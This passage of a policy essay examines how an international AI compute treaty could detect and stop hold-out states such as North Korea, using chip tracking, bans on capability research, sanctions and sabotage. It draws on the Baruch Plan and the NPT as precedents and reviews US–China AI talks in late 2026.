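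*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier draft, would ban both civilian and military systems above a "moratorium threshold". Members would investigate credible threats and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. That procedure would be weak against North Korea, because China and Russia can veto any action by the Security Council. The MIRI draft would give Russia no veto unless the United States and China added it to their council, but either of those two countries could still block the other's proposals.

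*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that the proposals generally set lower compute limits than legislation does. A lower limit leaves a wider safety margin, but a hold-out can exceed it with fewer chips. About 160 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could complete 10^24 FLOP in half a year, so members would have to look for much smaller sites than those that train frontier models.

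### Finding an undeclared data centre

Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to be easy to find because of their size and power use, and many are already publicly known. The table shows their estimates alongside each cluster's power and training capacity, which are calculated from the H100 figures used earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power with cooling | FLOP in 180 days | How easily others could find it |
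|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 170 MW | 6 × 10^26 | Easily |
| 10,000 | 17 MW | 6 × 10^25 | Probably also fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 1.7 MW | 6 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 170 kW | Under 6 × 10^23 | Perhaps with great difficulty |

Nobody has tested these judgements against a government that was trying to hide a site, but they suggest that a cluster able to repeat Grok 4's training within months would be large enough for other countries to notice. The 6,600-chip cluster that North Korea could perhaps afford falls in the uncertain range and is closer to the size that intelligence services can probably find.

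A small data centre may look like any other industrial building in a satellite image. Power records help if outsiders can see them. Spies and defectors can reveal what a building is for, which a photograph often can't.

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on the host country's government to help find small clusters. It could make owners report their chips, check distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and send the police to search suspicious sites. A state that refused to join would do none of this for foreign inspectors. Its neighbours and suppliers could still provide their sales records, so the search would have to concentrate on chips that went missing in other countries.

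That search would require very accurate records of chips. If China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents are a tenth of the world's total, about 20 million exist. An error of 0.1 per cent would leave 20,000 unaccounted for, about three times the number in the 6,600-chip cluster. Scher and colleagues therefore want members to trace existing chips and follow every new one from the factory to a declared site. Where tracking isn't possible, they would halt production. China would also have to account for the chips that smugglers have brought in.

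The limit of 16 H100s would also have to fall as methods improved. If they improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would drop to about five H100s after one year and below one after three. If they improved sixfold a year, it would drop below one within two years. Inspectors would then need to monitor gaming computers with a few good graphics cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

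Their solution is to ban research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it, and they would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. A hold-out could ignore the ban, but it would have to make its own discoveries instead of reading everyone else's. North Korea, with its small research community and old chips, would probably improve its methods much more slowly than the world does now. A single discovery on the scale of the transformer could still upset the plan.

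### Stopping a state that has nuclear weapons

Scher and colleagues propose that members who find a forbidden project first try to stop it with diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, governments could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Members would also agree not to obstruct reasonable measures that other members take against it.

Denying chips to North Korea is the most promising measure because it carries little risk of war. It also works better after the United States and China reach an agreement. If China had given up its own frontier training, it would have a strong reason to stop smuggled chips from reaching a neighbour that might overtake it.

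Additional sanctions would have less effect unless China cut off North Korea's oil, which it did not do to stop the nuclear programme. China's leaders might act differently if they believed that a North Korean superintelligence could destroy China too. Sanctions would be a much more serious threat to a Gulf state, which depends on foreign trade and American protection.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose threatening sabotage that would escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Sabotage does more lasting damage to a state that can't buy replacement chips, so export controls would strengthen the threat.

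The nuclear record shows that sabotage can be difficult against North Korea in particular. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear programme but couldn't reach the programme's isolated computers. A North Korean AI cluster might be isolated too, though it would still need a lot of electricity.

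Military force would be the most dangerous option, because North Korea can now strike Seoul with nuclear weapons as well as artillery. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. India hit several air bases in nuclear-armed Pakistan in May 2025, and the two countries soon agreed to a ceasefire. But a government could respond much more strongly to an attack on a project it considered essential to its survival. Using force against Russia would be even more dangerous than using it against North Korea, because Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons.

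Whether members used force would depend on how dangerous they believed the project to be. In a note to their draft, Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that shared their view might risk war to stop the project, but one that expected only better cyberattacks probably would not, so North Korea might doubt its threats.

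### Would it take a world government?

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what it might take to leave no hold-outs. He argued that if a technology ever lets a small group destroy civilisation, the world might need extremely effective surveillance and global governance to survive. Many people would consider that a disaster in itself. They can also object that a body able to inspect every laboratory could abuse that power.

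Belfield replies that compute controls need to cover very little hardware. He cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. The agreement he describes would involve a few chip-making countries and the largest data centres, and most computer users would never notice it. The IAEA gives this view some support, because it inspects nuclear sites around the world without governing the countries they are in.

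That reply is convincing for Belfield's own proposal, which tries to control frontier training. It is less convincing for the MIRI draft, under which three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would require monitoring. Many university departments could own that much hardware. The draft also restricts research and relies on closely watching people with the skills to do it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these powers. They suggest limiting each power to a narrow purpose, sharing control between countries and making decisions more open. They also argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That argument is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off.

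The draft agreement would create an unequal system, but not a world government. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and each could veto decisions. The vetoes would protect each from the other, but smaller countries would have little protection if the two agreed.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the agreement is supposed to achieve. To stop a small state from building a frontier-sized cluster, the agreement's members have to control the chip supply and watch for large sites. They would have to become much more intrusive to prevent every state from ever reaching a fixed level of AI capability, as the hardware needed to reach that level shrinks.

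### The Baruch Plan and the states left out

The Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining to the production of fissile material. The authority would punish violators, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

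The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was useless without Soviet agreement, because the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build the next bomb.

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied this period for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that secrecy can make cooperation harder, and that radical plans for international control can win wide support when a technology seems to threaten humanity's survival, though that support may be weak or cynical. This suggests that a government may praise an AI treaty in public while using the negotiations to protect its own lead.

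The NPT later succeeded with a less ambitious bargain that let five countries keep their weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that by then both superpowers wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The treaty could also succeed without every country joining at the start. France and China, which already had the bomb, joined only in 1992, more than 20 years after the treaty took effect.

India condemned the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and stayed out. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group nevertheless exempted India from some of its rules, because by then the United States wanted the country as a partner. Countries could make a similar exception to an AI agreement for a Gulf state whose investment they needed, and other hold-outs would see that they too might get exemptions without joining.

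Belfield admits that critics could call his proposed agreement unfair for the same reasons as the NPT. He expects complaints from countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which want many chips but don't yet have strong rules for frontier AI. To make membership more attractive, the agency he proposes would help countries build their skills and give them access to computing. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes.

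Such offers would appeal most to countries that want AI for medicine, education or business. North Korea also wants security from attack, which a subscription to someone else's model wouldn't provide. It accepted the 1994 freeze on its plutonium programme, so a bargain over AI may be possible. But the members would need to check that it wasn't continuing the work elsewhere, as it did with uranium.

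An agreement also needs to cover Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but can't join many treaties because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Taiwan isn't a member of the NPT, but it allows IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

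The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, but they have not agreed to limit training. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks did not cover export controls on chips.

Later that week the governments agreed to set up an alert channel and a dialogue about AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The two governments' descriptions of it, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), cover exchanges about risks and benefits, and neither mentions third countries.

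In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

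A binding limit still looks unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. If that community spread stronger open-weight models, a state that later refused to join an agreement would have better models to start from.

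An agreement on hold-outs would need the United States and China to cooperate on the same kind of controls on chip exports to third countries that they are now fighting over. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the United States announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using those chips through foreign data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

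Trump and Xi can already discuss a third country's weapons. In his opening remarks to Xi, Trump spoke of their shared interest in ensuring that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The talks have produced no comparable statement about other countries' AI. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
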